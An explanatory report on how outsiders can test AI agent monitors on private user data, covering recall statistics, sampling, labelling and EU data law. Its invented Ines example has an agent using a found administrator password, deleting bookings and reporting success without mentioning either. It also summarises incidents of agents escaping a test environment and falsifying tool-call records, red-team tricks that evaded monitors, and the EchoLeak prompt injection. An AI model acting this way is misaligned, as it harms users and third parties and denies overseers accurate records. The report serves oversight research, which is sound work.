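# Testing AI Agent Monitors on Private User Data Without Exposing Users

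## What agent monitors do and why outsiders cannot test them on real traffic

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a code shell or an email account. Agents write software, answer messages and move files, often for hours with nobody watching. The companies that run them therefore also run monitors. A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads records of what agents did and flags any that look harmful for someone to investigate.

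The obvious way to test whether a monitor works is to take many real agent records, find out which ones contain harm, and count how many of those the monitor flagged. But real records contain people's mail, passwords and business secrets, which companies have good reason to keep from outsiders. Several methods, some borrowed from medical research and official statistics, are meant to provide part of the answer without exposing the people in the records.

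### One trajectory, from request to review

In an invented example, Ines runs a two-person company that makes booking software for veterinary clinics, and she has given an agent access to her email and files. One evening she tells it that a clinic's monthly export keeps failing, and asks it to read the clinic's emails, find the fault and send the clinic a corrected file. She adds that she is having surgery in the morning and cannot answer questions.

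The agent searches Ines's mailbox and opens eleven messages from the clinic's manager, one of which complains at length about a nurse the clinic plans to dismiss. It then opens the company's source code and fixes the fault in the export script. To produce the file, it tries to open the clinic's live database but is refused because Ines's account has no access. It searches the mailbox for the word "password" and finds an old email in which her business partner, Tom, sent around an administrator login. It logs in, deletes forty bookings that were blocking the export, and sends the file. In its closing message, it tells Ines that the export works again and the clinic has its file.

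That message is true, but it gives no hint of the borrowed login or the deleted bookings. To detect them, a monitor needs the trajectory, which is the full record of one agent run, including the instructions, the agent's reasoning where the company logs it, the tool calls and the tool results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) argues for watching the whole run because many failures leave no visible trace in the final output. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about testing, since only the logs show how an agent achieved its score.

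A monitor may check each action before it takes effect, which lets it block the login, or it may read the trajectory afterwards. Both kinds are in use. *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's tests of a monitor at Google DeepMind that reads trajectories afterwards and one at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that checks each action.

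If an after-the-fact monitor flags Ines's trajectory, a person probably won't read it, even if the flag is correct, assuming the company's review works like Anthropic's review of its own internal agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of them. Automated filters and AI-written summaries determine which 50.

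If the trajectory does reach a reviewer, the reviewer decides whether the agent did something harmful. That judgment is a label, and testers score monitors against labels, which may come from a person or from another model. Three numbers follow from the comparison:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful trajectories that the monitor flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags.
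- Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that are truly harmful.

Recall, false alarm rate and precision can differ widely for the same monitor. If a monitor checks a million harmless trajectories and 100 harmful ones, and flags 1,000 of the harmless and 80 of the harmful, its recall is 80%, its false alarm rate is 0.1%, and its precision is about 7%.

### What is private in the record, and why deleting names does not help enough

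Ines's trajectory is private deployment data, meaning non-public trajectories and conversations from real users or organisations. It includes information about Ines herself, such as the surgery, and about people who never used the agent and do not know that it read about them (the clinic's manager, Tom, and the nurse). It also contains a working administrator password and the company's source code, which may be most of what the company owns. Users can type such things into an ordinary chat, but an agent retrieves them itself. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists agents' stored memory and login credentials as exposures that single-turn language models lack.

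Removing Ines, Tom, the clinic and every email address from the record would not be enough to protect the people in it. The result would be de-identified data, which has no names or account identifiers but may still contain enough detail for someone to recognise a person. This record would still describe a two-person firm that makes booking software for vets, whose owner had surgery on a known date, and one of whose clients was about to dismiss a nurse. A competitor could work out the firm, and the nurse could work out the rest. The record would also still contain a working password to the database.

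Qi and colleagues recommend that companies redact agent logs and keep personal information in them to a minimum, which does lower the exposure. But heavy redaction can also remove the evidence reviewers need to label trajectories for a monitor test. Ines's trajectory is harmful because of whose password the agent used and how it got it. If the company blanks out the login, the old email and the refusal, a reviewer can no longer tell a misused credential from routine work and has to guess the label.

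Attacks from outside raise the same difficulty. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, in which a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Because the attack in such a trajectory is someone else's email, a tester who protects third parties by removing their messages also removes what the monitor was supposed to detect.

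### What OpenAI's figures leave open

Companies do publish some results from monitoring their own staff's agents. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The trade news site IT Brief UK reported that the system had by then run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked the agent. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of trajectories went on to further review.

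These figures are useful for measuring workload, but readers cannot calculate recall from them without knowing how many harmful trajectories the monitor missed. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 alerts were genuine misbehaviour. Recall would be 91% if the monitor missed another 50 cases and 9% if it missed 5,000, but OpenAI would have published the same figures either way. Readers cannot calculate precision either, because "many" is too vague to show how many alerts were staged tests, false alarms or genuine misbehaviour.

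The monitor rated no cases at the highest severity level. This could be because no agent schemed, or because the monitor did not detect one that did, since a scheming agent would try to look harmless.

OpenAI did offer some evidence on misses. Its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, along with others. This shows that the monitor can detect some problems, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that it tells us little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

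An incident in July 2026 showed that harm can escape even a skilled monitor if the monitor is not running or the transcript is inaccurate. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the incident. OpenAI has since widened its coverage. Agents also learned during the incident to falsify the record of their tool calls, so the transcripts did not match what they had done. Outside investigators found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed and estimated that about a tenth of agent activity was missing from the transcripts.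 Even someone who could read every private trajectory would therefore have to allow for false or incomplete records.

OpenAI's March figures cover employees' coding work inside the company. Ines's agent handles other people's mail and a client's database, so those figures don't show whether a monitor would do better or worse on her trajectory.

### What outside auditors get to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sorts the access that companies give to outsiders, such as auditors, into four levels. Gray-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. The fourth level, outside-the-box access, is separate from the other three. The right-hand column of the table below applies these levels to testing monitors.

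| Access level | What the outsider gets | What it would allow in a monitor test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and analyses the outputs | Feeding the monitor invented trajectories, if the company opens the monitor to outsiders |
| Gray-box | A partial view inside, such as written reasoning or output probabilities | Seeing some of the reasons for a flag |
| White-box | Full internal activations, weights and architecture | Studying the model on which the monitor runs |
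| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, logs and similar material | Reading logged trajectories, if the logs on offer include them |

Real traffic can enter only through the kind of access in the last row, which was also one of the least available. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators in January 2026 had the same access as any member of the public, and that access to source code, training data and internal evaluation results was highly limited. They list system logs and monitoring dashboards among the things a company might show an auditor, but note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets.

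Access has widened quickly since then, mostly through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe the first, in which a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent monitors. The monitoring entirely missed calls to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Changing one setting could make an agent's traffic appear to come from elsewhere, so that it was much less likely to be monitored. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even when they were given a warning about the attack.

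Between July and August, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did something similar at OpenAI. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that the pair used the internal codebase, the monitors' prompts and about a dozen interviews. They focused on how much agent activity OpenAI monitors and whether an agent could switch the monitoring off.

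Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

All of the completed tests above concern companies' *internal* agents, and so do the newest proposals. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims about monitors for outsiders to check, the first being that monitors cover every internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues also concentrate on internal use, and ask that evaluators see as much as employees who do comparable work. By that standard, if a company does not let its own safety staff see customers' trajectories, its evaluators would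 not see them either. Evaluators may also have their own reasons not to hold such material. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a breach report that a security consultant had written for it. An outsider with copies of private trajectories might face a similar demand.

A brief search in December 2026 found no published case in which someone outside a company tested an agent monitor on private user traffic. Companies may have allowed such tests without announcing them.

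Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the nearest precedent, a pilot test of auto mode, the Anthropic feature that decides whether a coding agent's next action may go ahead. Apollo, which tests AI models and also sells a monitoring product, inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions and examined how the monitor responded. Anthropic acted on its recommendations. Apollo does not state whose sessions these were. The failures were synthetic attacks, meaning harmful actions that testers make up to see whether a monitor flags them. Using real sessions makes the setting realistic, but the test still measures recall only on harms that the testers thought of.

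Other outsiders have also had to build their own deployments for testing monitors. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) tested the prompt from a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used, in a hypothetical deployment with an openly available model as the agent.

### The available routes

Testers who want to get closer to real use than this have the following options.

- They can work with conversations that users have made public, which stand in poorly for agent traffic, or ask the developer to replay its private traffic and report what happened.
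- Companies in one sector can exchange reports of threats and incidents through a membership organisation known as an information-sharing body, or ISAC, and testers can check a monitor against those cases.
- In a trusted research environment, approved researchers analyse sensitive data on a controlled computer system and cannot take the data away, while a data clean room is narrower and accepts only approved queries, returning only results about groups.
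- An AI model can summarise private conversations, so that researchers study the summaries and leave the originals unread.
- With federated evaluation, testers send the same test to several data holders, who run it locally and return only scores or counts.
- A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, and through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, both sides can confirm which program is running in it.
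- Differential privacy protects the published result by adding random noise, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's or one record's data can change it; the privacy budget, epsilon, sets how strict that limit is.

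## Deciding what to measure and how many real cases it takes

Which of these routes a tester needs depends on what the test is meant to show. "The monitor works" can mean at least six things. Testing one of them requires no private content, while testing another may require tens of thousands of private trajectories.

| Claim | How testers get the number | Private data it takes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate on ordinary traffic | Label the flagged trajectories | About a thousand trajectories in the example below |
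| Recall on harm that occurs naturally | Label the flagged trajectories and a sample of the unflagged ones | Often tens of thousands of trajectories |
| Recall on synthetic attacks placed among real trajectories | Insert known attacks and count how many the monitor flags | Real trajectories as a setting, mostly without labels |
| Share of traffic covered | Compare the monitor's log with a log of all agent runs | Counts, no content |
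| Time to detection | Measure the gap between the harmful action and the flag or review | Timestamps for each harm that somebody found |
| Decline as usage changes | Repeat the other measurements | A fresh sample each time |

### Choosing the claim

Testers have to define "harmful" before they count anything. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* advises analysts to fix their purpose first, because the purpose determines how much proof they need. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over a million coding-agent tasks. Most flagged events did not come from adversarial intent, and often an agent had misread its instructions or been too eager to reach the user's goal. Ines's agent, with its borrowed login, was also overeager. A monitor could catch nearly every such case and still miss an agent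 that hides what it is doing, so a recall figure means little unless the tester says which kind of harm it covers.

Real traffic may contain no cases of deliberate concealment, so testers make up their own. If they insert 1,000 attacks and the monitor flags 800, its recall on attacks of that kind is 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. But real attacks may look different. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on how the testers had made the attacks, so no single figure from such a test can be taken as the monitor's recall in deployment.

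Coverage, the share of traffic a monitor reads, is easier to measure, and a gap in it can matter more than a weak monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, lists how much internal traffic Anthropic's monitors read. They read everything in one class of agent traffic, 25% and 5% in two others, 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest. A monitor with 80% recall that reads 0.2% of some traffic would catch about one in 600 harmful trajectories in that traffic. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

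The same summary describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic monitored neither that agent nor its sub-agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to check this against. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

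Time to detection matters because some harm can be reversed only for a while. If a reviewer had seen Ines's trajectory within an hour, the clinic could have restored the forty bookings before anyone turned up for an appointment. But detection can take months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched its transcripts in two stages, sent 9.2 million for closer review, and found an incident from January only in August. An average detection time also leaves out harms nobody has found yet, so it understates the delay.

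Any of these numbers can go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a monitor calibrated last quarter may look unchanged to its operators even though it now sends different cases to human reviewers. It recommends versioned records that link each verdict to the monitor's configuration at the time. Testers can also run each new version of a monitor on an old set of labelled trajectories, which takes little effort and shows whether the monitor behaves differently. But old trajectories can't show how it handles new agents or new kinds of work, so testers need new private data for that.

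### One million trajectories, 100 of them harmful

Recall on naturally occurring harm is the hardest of the six to establish. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful trajectories and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose the company's agents complete 1,000,000 trajectories in a month.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
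| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The tester does not have this table. At the start, the tester knows only that the monitor flagged 1,080 trajectories and left 998,920 alone.

Reviewers can read all 1,080 flagged trajectories and find the 80 harmful ones, which gives a precision of about 7% and a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. They don't know exactly how many trajectories are harmless, but a few hundred harmful trajectories that the monitor missed among a million would hardly change the false alarm rate.

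As with OpenAI's figures, recall is unknown because it depends on how many cases the monitor missed, and those cases are among the 998,920 trajectories that nobody has read.

If the unflagged trajectories include 20 misses in total, reviewers who label a random sample of 10,000 will most likely find none. A sample of that size contains 0.2 misses on average, and about 82% of such samples contain none.

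Statisticians use the rule of three when a sample contains no examples of an event. If the event does not occur in *n* randomly chosen cases, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a rate above about 3/*n* would produce an empty sample less than 5% of the time.

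Here *n* is 10,000, so the miss rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 misses among the 998,920 unflagged trajectories. Recall would then be 80/380, or about 21%. The monitor's true recall is 80%, but after reading more than 11,000 private trajectories, the testers have shown only that it is at least about 21%.

Larger samples help, though slowly.

| Unflagged trajectories labelled, with no misses found | Misses still possible | Recall exceeds | Chance of finding no misses when there are 20 |
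|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 21% | 82% |
| 40,000 | 75 | 52% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 73% | 12% |

In general, suppose the monitor caught *C* harmful trajectories and left *U* trajectories unflagged. To show that recall exceeds *R*, reviewers must label about 3*UR* / (*C*(1 − *R*)) of the unflagged trajectories and find no misses. In this example, showing that recall exceeds 70% would require labeling about 87,000 trajectories.

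The last column of the table matters for planning such a test because reviewers who label 100,000 trajectories will probably find a miss or two, and each one weakens the result. If they find two, which is the average, the 95% upper limit rises from 3 events to 6.3. That allows 63 misses in the whole pile, so the test can show only that recall exceeds 56%. At five minutes per trajectory, 100,000 labels would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

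A small sample can also make recall look too low. About one time in six, a sample of 10,000 will contain exactly one of the 20 misses. Scaling up from that one case gives an estimate of 100 misses and a recall of 44%, about half the true recall. Any noise the company adds to the published counts to protect individuals makes the estimate even less certain.

### Sampling more heavily where the score is high

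Most of the 10,000 labeled trajectories gave no reason for suspicion. Many monitors produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so a missed case will often score just below it. Testers can therefore sample high-scoring trajectories more heavily and then correct for the oversampling.

Social media companies have the same problem with rare violations of their rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Apart from an adjustment for views, the system gives each item a weight of *s*^γ + ε, where *s* is a risk score from an existing model, γ sets how strongly the score counts, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.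 When analysts add up the results, they divide each item's count by its chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-200 chance counts 200 times.

In the monitor example, suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged trajectories contain 16 of the 20 misses. Reviewers label 5,000 of those 20,000 and another 5,000 from the remaining 978,920. On average, they find four misses in the high-scoring group. Each counts four times because they labeled a quarter of that group. This gives an estimate of 16 misses and a recall of 83%, close to the true 80%. They would need to label about 200,000 trajectories to find four misses by purely random sampling.

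Similarly, at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as large a share of violations in their samples as when they sampled the same number of items by views alone. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compared several sampling methods using 100 to 600 labels. At 100 labels, the error was about 8 to 13 times smaller with weighting by score than with random sampling, while simply dividing the data into groups made almost no difference.

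The saving depends on misses having high scores. The 5,000 labels in the low-scoring group revealed no misses, but by the rule of three that group could still hold almost 590. Without an assumption about the scores, the testers can show only that recall exceeds about 12%, a weaker bound than the 21% from random sampling. About one time in 50, they will find one of the four low-scoring misses. That miss would count as almost 200 and lower the recall estimate from 83% to 27%.

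*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor classifier makes this kind of sampling less efficient but cannot bias it, because a person labels each case. That is true of the average over many repeated samples, but a company that runs one audit gets only one sample. If the monitor's misses are rare and low-scoring, that sample will usually make the monitor look better than it is.

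Relying too heavily on the score is also a mistake. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues in which 0.5% of items had violations, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the range of uncertainty by 46%, but raising it to 4 made the range almost three times as wide as it was at 1. When they made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the range widened by up to 63%. Harm in the monitor example is 50 times rarer than violations were in that simulation, so the ranges would be even wider.

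The estimate also doesn't cover trajectories that could not have been selected, including runs the company never logged and runs from customers whose data it is not allowed to sample.

An agent that hides its actions from the monitor will get a low score, so the monitor's own score is a poor guide to the most important misses. Testers can instead use a different model's score or simple rules. For example, a rule that selects every run in which an agent used a password it had found by searching would include Ines's trajectory, whatever score the monitor gave it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise says that audits must include groups of cases in which the monitor is expected to fail.

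### Who labels private trajectories

All these calculations assume that somebody can read the trajectories and judge them correctly. Company staff could do this without the data leaving the company, but they have a stake in the result and limited time. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 trajectories a week by hand, and at that rate 10,000 labels would take almost four years.

Vetted outsiders have less of a stake, and a recent case gives some idea of how much work and money their review can take. Charnock and colleagues report that the METR and Redwood Research team investigating the Hugging Face incident worked through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The visit was planned for two days but took six, and the analysis cost about $400,000 in AI model fees. The team had to give much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The records came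 from OpenAI's internal agents, so the team did not also have to deal with customers' private mail.

An AI judge is a model that labels trajectories according to written instructions. It can read far more than human reviewers, and it spares users from having a stranger read their records. Pinterest's AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time. Anthropic used an AI judge on private text after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had been off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. According to rud.is, the judge, a prompted Claude model, searched the transcripts Anthropic still had. It flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

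Human and model reviewers cannot always determine from the record whether an action was harmful. Suppose Tom had told Ines over lunch that the agent could use his login. The trajectory would look the same, but using the login would not be misuse. Ines could clear this up, but asking her would reveal that somebody has read her agent's work. Testers need a "cannot tell" label and should report how often reviewers used it.

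Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when they are tired. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests slipping known failures into reviewers' queues to see how many they catch. For real past cases, it proposes giving some reviewers ample time to reach a careful verdict, then comparing their verdicts with those reached under a normal workload.

### How wrong labels distort recall

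When harm is rare, mislabeling even a few harmless trajectories as harmful can greatly lower a recall estimate. Suppose an AI judge labels the 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged trajectories and mislabels one harmless trajectory in 2,000. It will report about five misses, probably none of them real. Scaled up to all unflagged trajectories, those five become 500, and measured recall falls to 80/580, or 14%.

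*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found the same effect in medical diagnosis. When 10% of cases had the disease, an AI labeller that recognised 90% of the sick and 95% of the healthy could make a diagnostic model's measured recall wrong by as much as 37 percentage points. Making the labeller better at recognising healthy cases helped far more than making it better at recognising sick ones. Harm in the monitor example is a thousand times rarer than the disease was in that study.

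There is a standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends together with a set of human-labelled examples to estimate the judge's error rates. If *r* is the share of harmful cases that the judge recognises and *f* the share of harmless cases that it wrongly calls harmful, then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This works well when harm is common, but not in the monitor example. There, the true miss rate is 0.002% and *f* is 0.05%, or 25 times as large, so a slight error in *f* can be larger than the miss rate itself. People would have to label about five million harmless trajectories, five times the month's traffic, to know *f* to within 0.002 percentage points.

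Having people check everything the judge calls harmful is much easier. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* notes that people can easily sort real cases from false ones by hand when events are rare, such as a deleted database, so analysts should design their search to avoid misses. The judge could read all 998,920 unflagged trajectories. It would mistake around 500 harmless ones for harmful and, if it recognises nine in ten of the harmful ones, find 18 of the 20 that the monitor missed. People would label these roughly 520 trajectories and the 1,080 that the monitor flagged, and would calculate a recall of 80/98, or 82%. That is about 1,600 labels in all, far fewer than the random sample required, though a machine would have read every user's record.

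The accuracy of that result depends on how well the judge recognises what the monitor missed. If the judge is a similar model with similar instructions, it may miss the same things. If it recognised only 5 of the 20 misses, the testers would calculate a recall of 80/85, or 94%, and their data would not show that this was too high. Testers can check for this by giving the judge harmful trajectories that the monitor is known to have missed, for instance from incidents that came to light because a user complained. They should also have people label some trajectories that both the monitor and the judge passed. Pinterest sends a random subsample of its items to human reviewers for the same reason.

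### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The published evidence on company monitors falls well short of this. In a 2026 study from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Jørgensen and Homewood examined what companies disclose about offline, or after-the-fact, monitoring of their internal agents. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic attacks to measure how well their monitors work, and they knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. In its June 2026 post, Google DeepMind names coverage, recall and time to response as its three measures but gives no figures.

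GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot judge either company's monitoring from what it has published. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, and Charnock and colleagues put the reported rate at above 80%. But later filters can discard a flagged trajectory, and Anthropic does not report how many attacks reach a human reviewer. In the worked example, the monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful trajectories. If the filters kept 60 of those and reviewers recognised 54 as harmful, the company would act on 54% of the harmful trajectories. OpenAI's main evidence, that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported, has the weakness described earlier.

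Anthropic has acknowledged gaps of this kind. Charnock and colleagues note that the company has not extensively evaluated the summaries and human review at the end of its process, and that it sometimes changes its filters without checking the effect on recall. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic amended the section on monitoring during training to say that it had stress-tested one key component, not the full system.

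GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the whole process sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers escalate;
4. report how much time passes between an attack and its detection;
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

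Readers could multiply the first three figures to estimate the share of attacks that people act on. For example, if a company monitors half of its traffic, 60% of the attacks there reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those, then people act on 27% of attacks. This assumes that attacks are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored traffic.

None of the five recommendations includes labeling a sample of unflagged trajectories. That makes sense for GovAI's subject, since a company's internal traffic may contain no real sabotage. But it is a serious omission for anyone who applies the list to customers' agents, because overeager ones may do real damage every day. A company could follow all five recommendations, and its customers would still not know how much of that damage the monitor misses. Even the fifth is hard to check for customers' agents without private data, because somebody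 has to compare the made-up attacks with what agents do in real users' accounts.

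## Checking what the law allows

Before anyone labels 10,000 unflagged trajectories, a lawyer will want to know whether the tester may see them. The questions, in roughly the order they come up, are whether the trajectories are personal data, who controls them, whether the company collected them for a purpose that covers testing a monitor, whether it may show them to an outsider, and whether anyone can force it to do so if it refuses. The answers differ by country. In this example, Ines and the clinic are in Ireland and their agent comes from an American company, so both European and American law are relevant.

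### Is a trajectory personal data?

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, which is any information relating to a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Whether a person can be identified depends on all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If nobody could identify a person by those means, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply. A company pseudonymises data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately, so it can still link each record to a person.

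By that test, Ines's trajectory would not be anonymous even with the names removed, because its other details would identify her firm. It also contains other people's data.

| What the trajectory contains | Whose personal data it is | What makes it harder to use |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's remark about her surgery | Ines's | Health data has extra protection |
| The manager's complaint about the nurse | The manager's, as an opinion, and the nurse's | Neither of them uses the agent or has seen its privacy notice |
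| Tom's email with the login | Tom's | The password may still work |
| The forty deleted bookings | The pet owners' | The clinic controls these records, and it never dealt with the AI company |

The source code is not personal data, though contracts and trade secret law protect it.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on pseudonymised data in September 2025, in a case known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that nobody had told them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three findings:

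1. A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, because it expresses that person's thinking.
2. Pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the codes really do prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal data in that recipient's hands.
3. The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collecting organisation could identify at the time. The SRB had to inform people whether or not Deloitte could work out who they were.

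The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions. But the GDPR has identical definitions, as the law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, so the ruling matters for companies too. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls the Court's view "relative" because the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

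Even with the second finding, a tester who receives full coded trajectories should assume that the GDPR applies. The outcome depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, as Inside Privacy explains in *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, and a trajectory from somebody's mailbox contains far more information that could identify them than a comment about a bank does. The argument that the data is anonymous is stronger if the tester receives only the monitor's score, the label and the type of action. It may also hold for a tester who works on a locked system without internet access.

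Because of the third finding, a company that wants outsiders to test its monitor next year should already be telling users, at least in general terms, that outsiders may receive their data.

Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and EU rules on cookies, data sharing and AI to cut compliance costs, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the Commission's change, keeping the existing definition and adding an amendment on pseudonymisation standards, according to White in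 *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the GDPR's current text and the Court's ruling still apply.

Critics have focused on AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council's position would open personal data to AI training, and the campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects to "massive loopholes for AI". Permission to train a model on personal data would not necessarily let a company give that data to an outsider to test a monitor, so testers should not rely on these changes.

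### Who controls it?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data for a controller and may act only on the controller's instructions.

If Ines had a personal account, the AI company would normally be the controller of her conversations. With a business account, her firm is usually the controller and the AI company is its processor. For the clinic's bookings, the clinic is the controller, Ines's firm works for the clinic, and the AI company works for Ines's firm.

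None of these people asked the AI company to test its monitor. A processor that uses data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, so the company has to justify the use itself and may also breach its contracts. It could argue that testing the monitor is part of keeping the service secure, which its contracts require. That argument is plausible when its own staff test the monitor on Ines's account, but much less so when a university takes the trajectories to compare five companies' monitors.

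Testers can avoid some of this by asking business customers for permission. A business can instruct its AI supplier to include its trajectories in a test, and a few dozen willing firms could supply the roughly one thousand trajectories needed to estimate a false alarm rate. Estimating recall on natural harm would require many more firms, and those that volunteer may be more careful with their agents than those that don't. Even then, Ines could not agree on the clinic's behalf to a new use of its bookings.

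### Purpose, research and sensitive data

Under the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it for incompatible ones. Whether a new use is compatible depends on its link to the original purpose, the context in which the company collected the data, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people, and the safeguards. If a company's privacy notice mentions safety monitoring, testing the monitor on traffic it already reads is closely related to that purpose.

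The GDPR treats later use of personal data for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the purpose it was collected for, provided that the researchers take no more data than they need and pseudonymise it where the work allows. The preamble counts applied and privately funded research as scientific research. But the EDPS argued in a 2020 opinion that the GDPR's special rules for research are for work that aims to add to society's knowledge and follows the methods and ethical standards of its field. By that measure, a company's quarterly check of its own filters has a poor claim to those rules. A study has a good claim if it has a written protocol and a commitment to publish the monitor's recall, however low.

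An outside tester who becomes a controller also needs a legal basis. Most would rely on legitimate interests, which means showing that the test serves a legitimate aim, that it needs this data, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the aim. Whether the test needs the data depends largely on which claim from the previous section the tester chose. Measuring coverage requires only counts, so a tester who asked for the content of 10,000 trajectories to do it would fail the second requirement. A tester who wants to measure recall on naturally occurring harm can explain why synthetic attacks are not a substitute.

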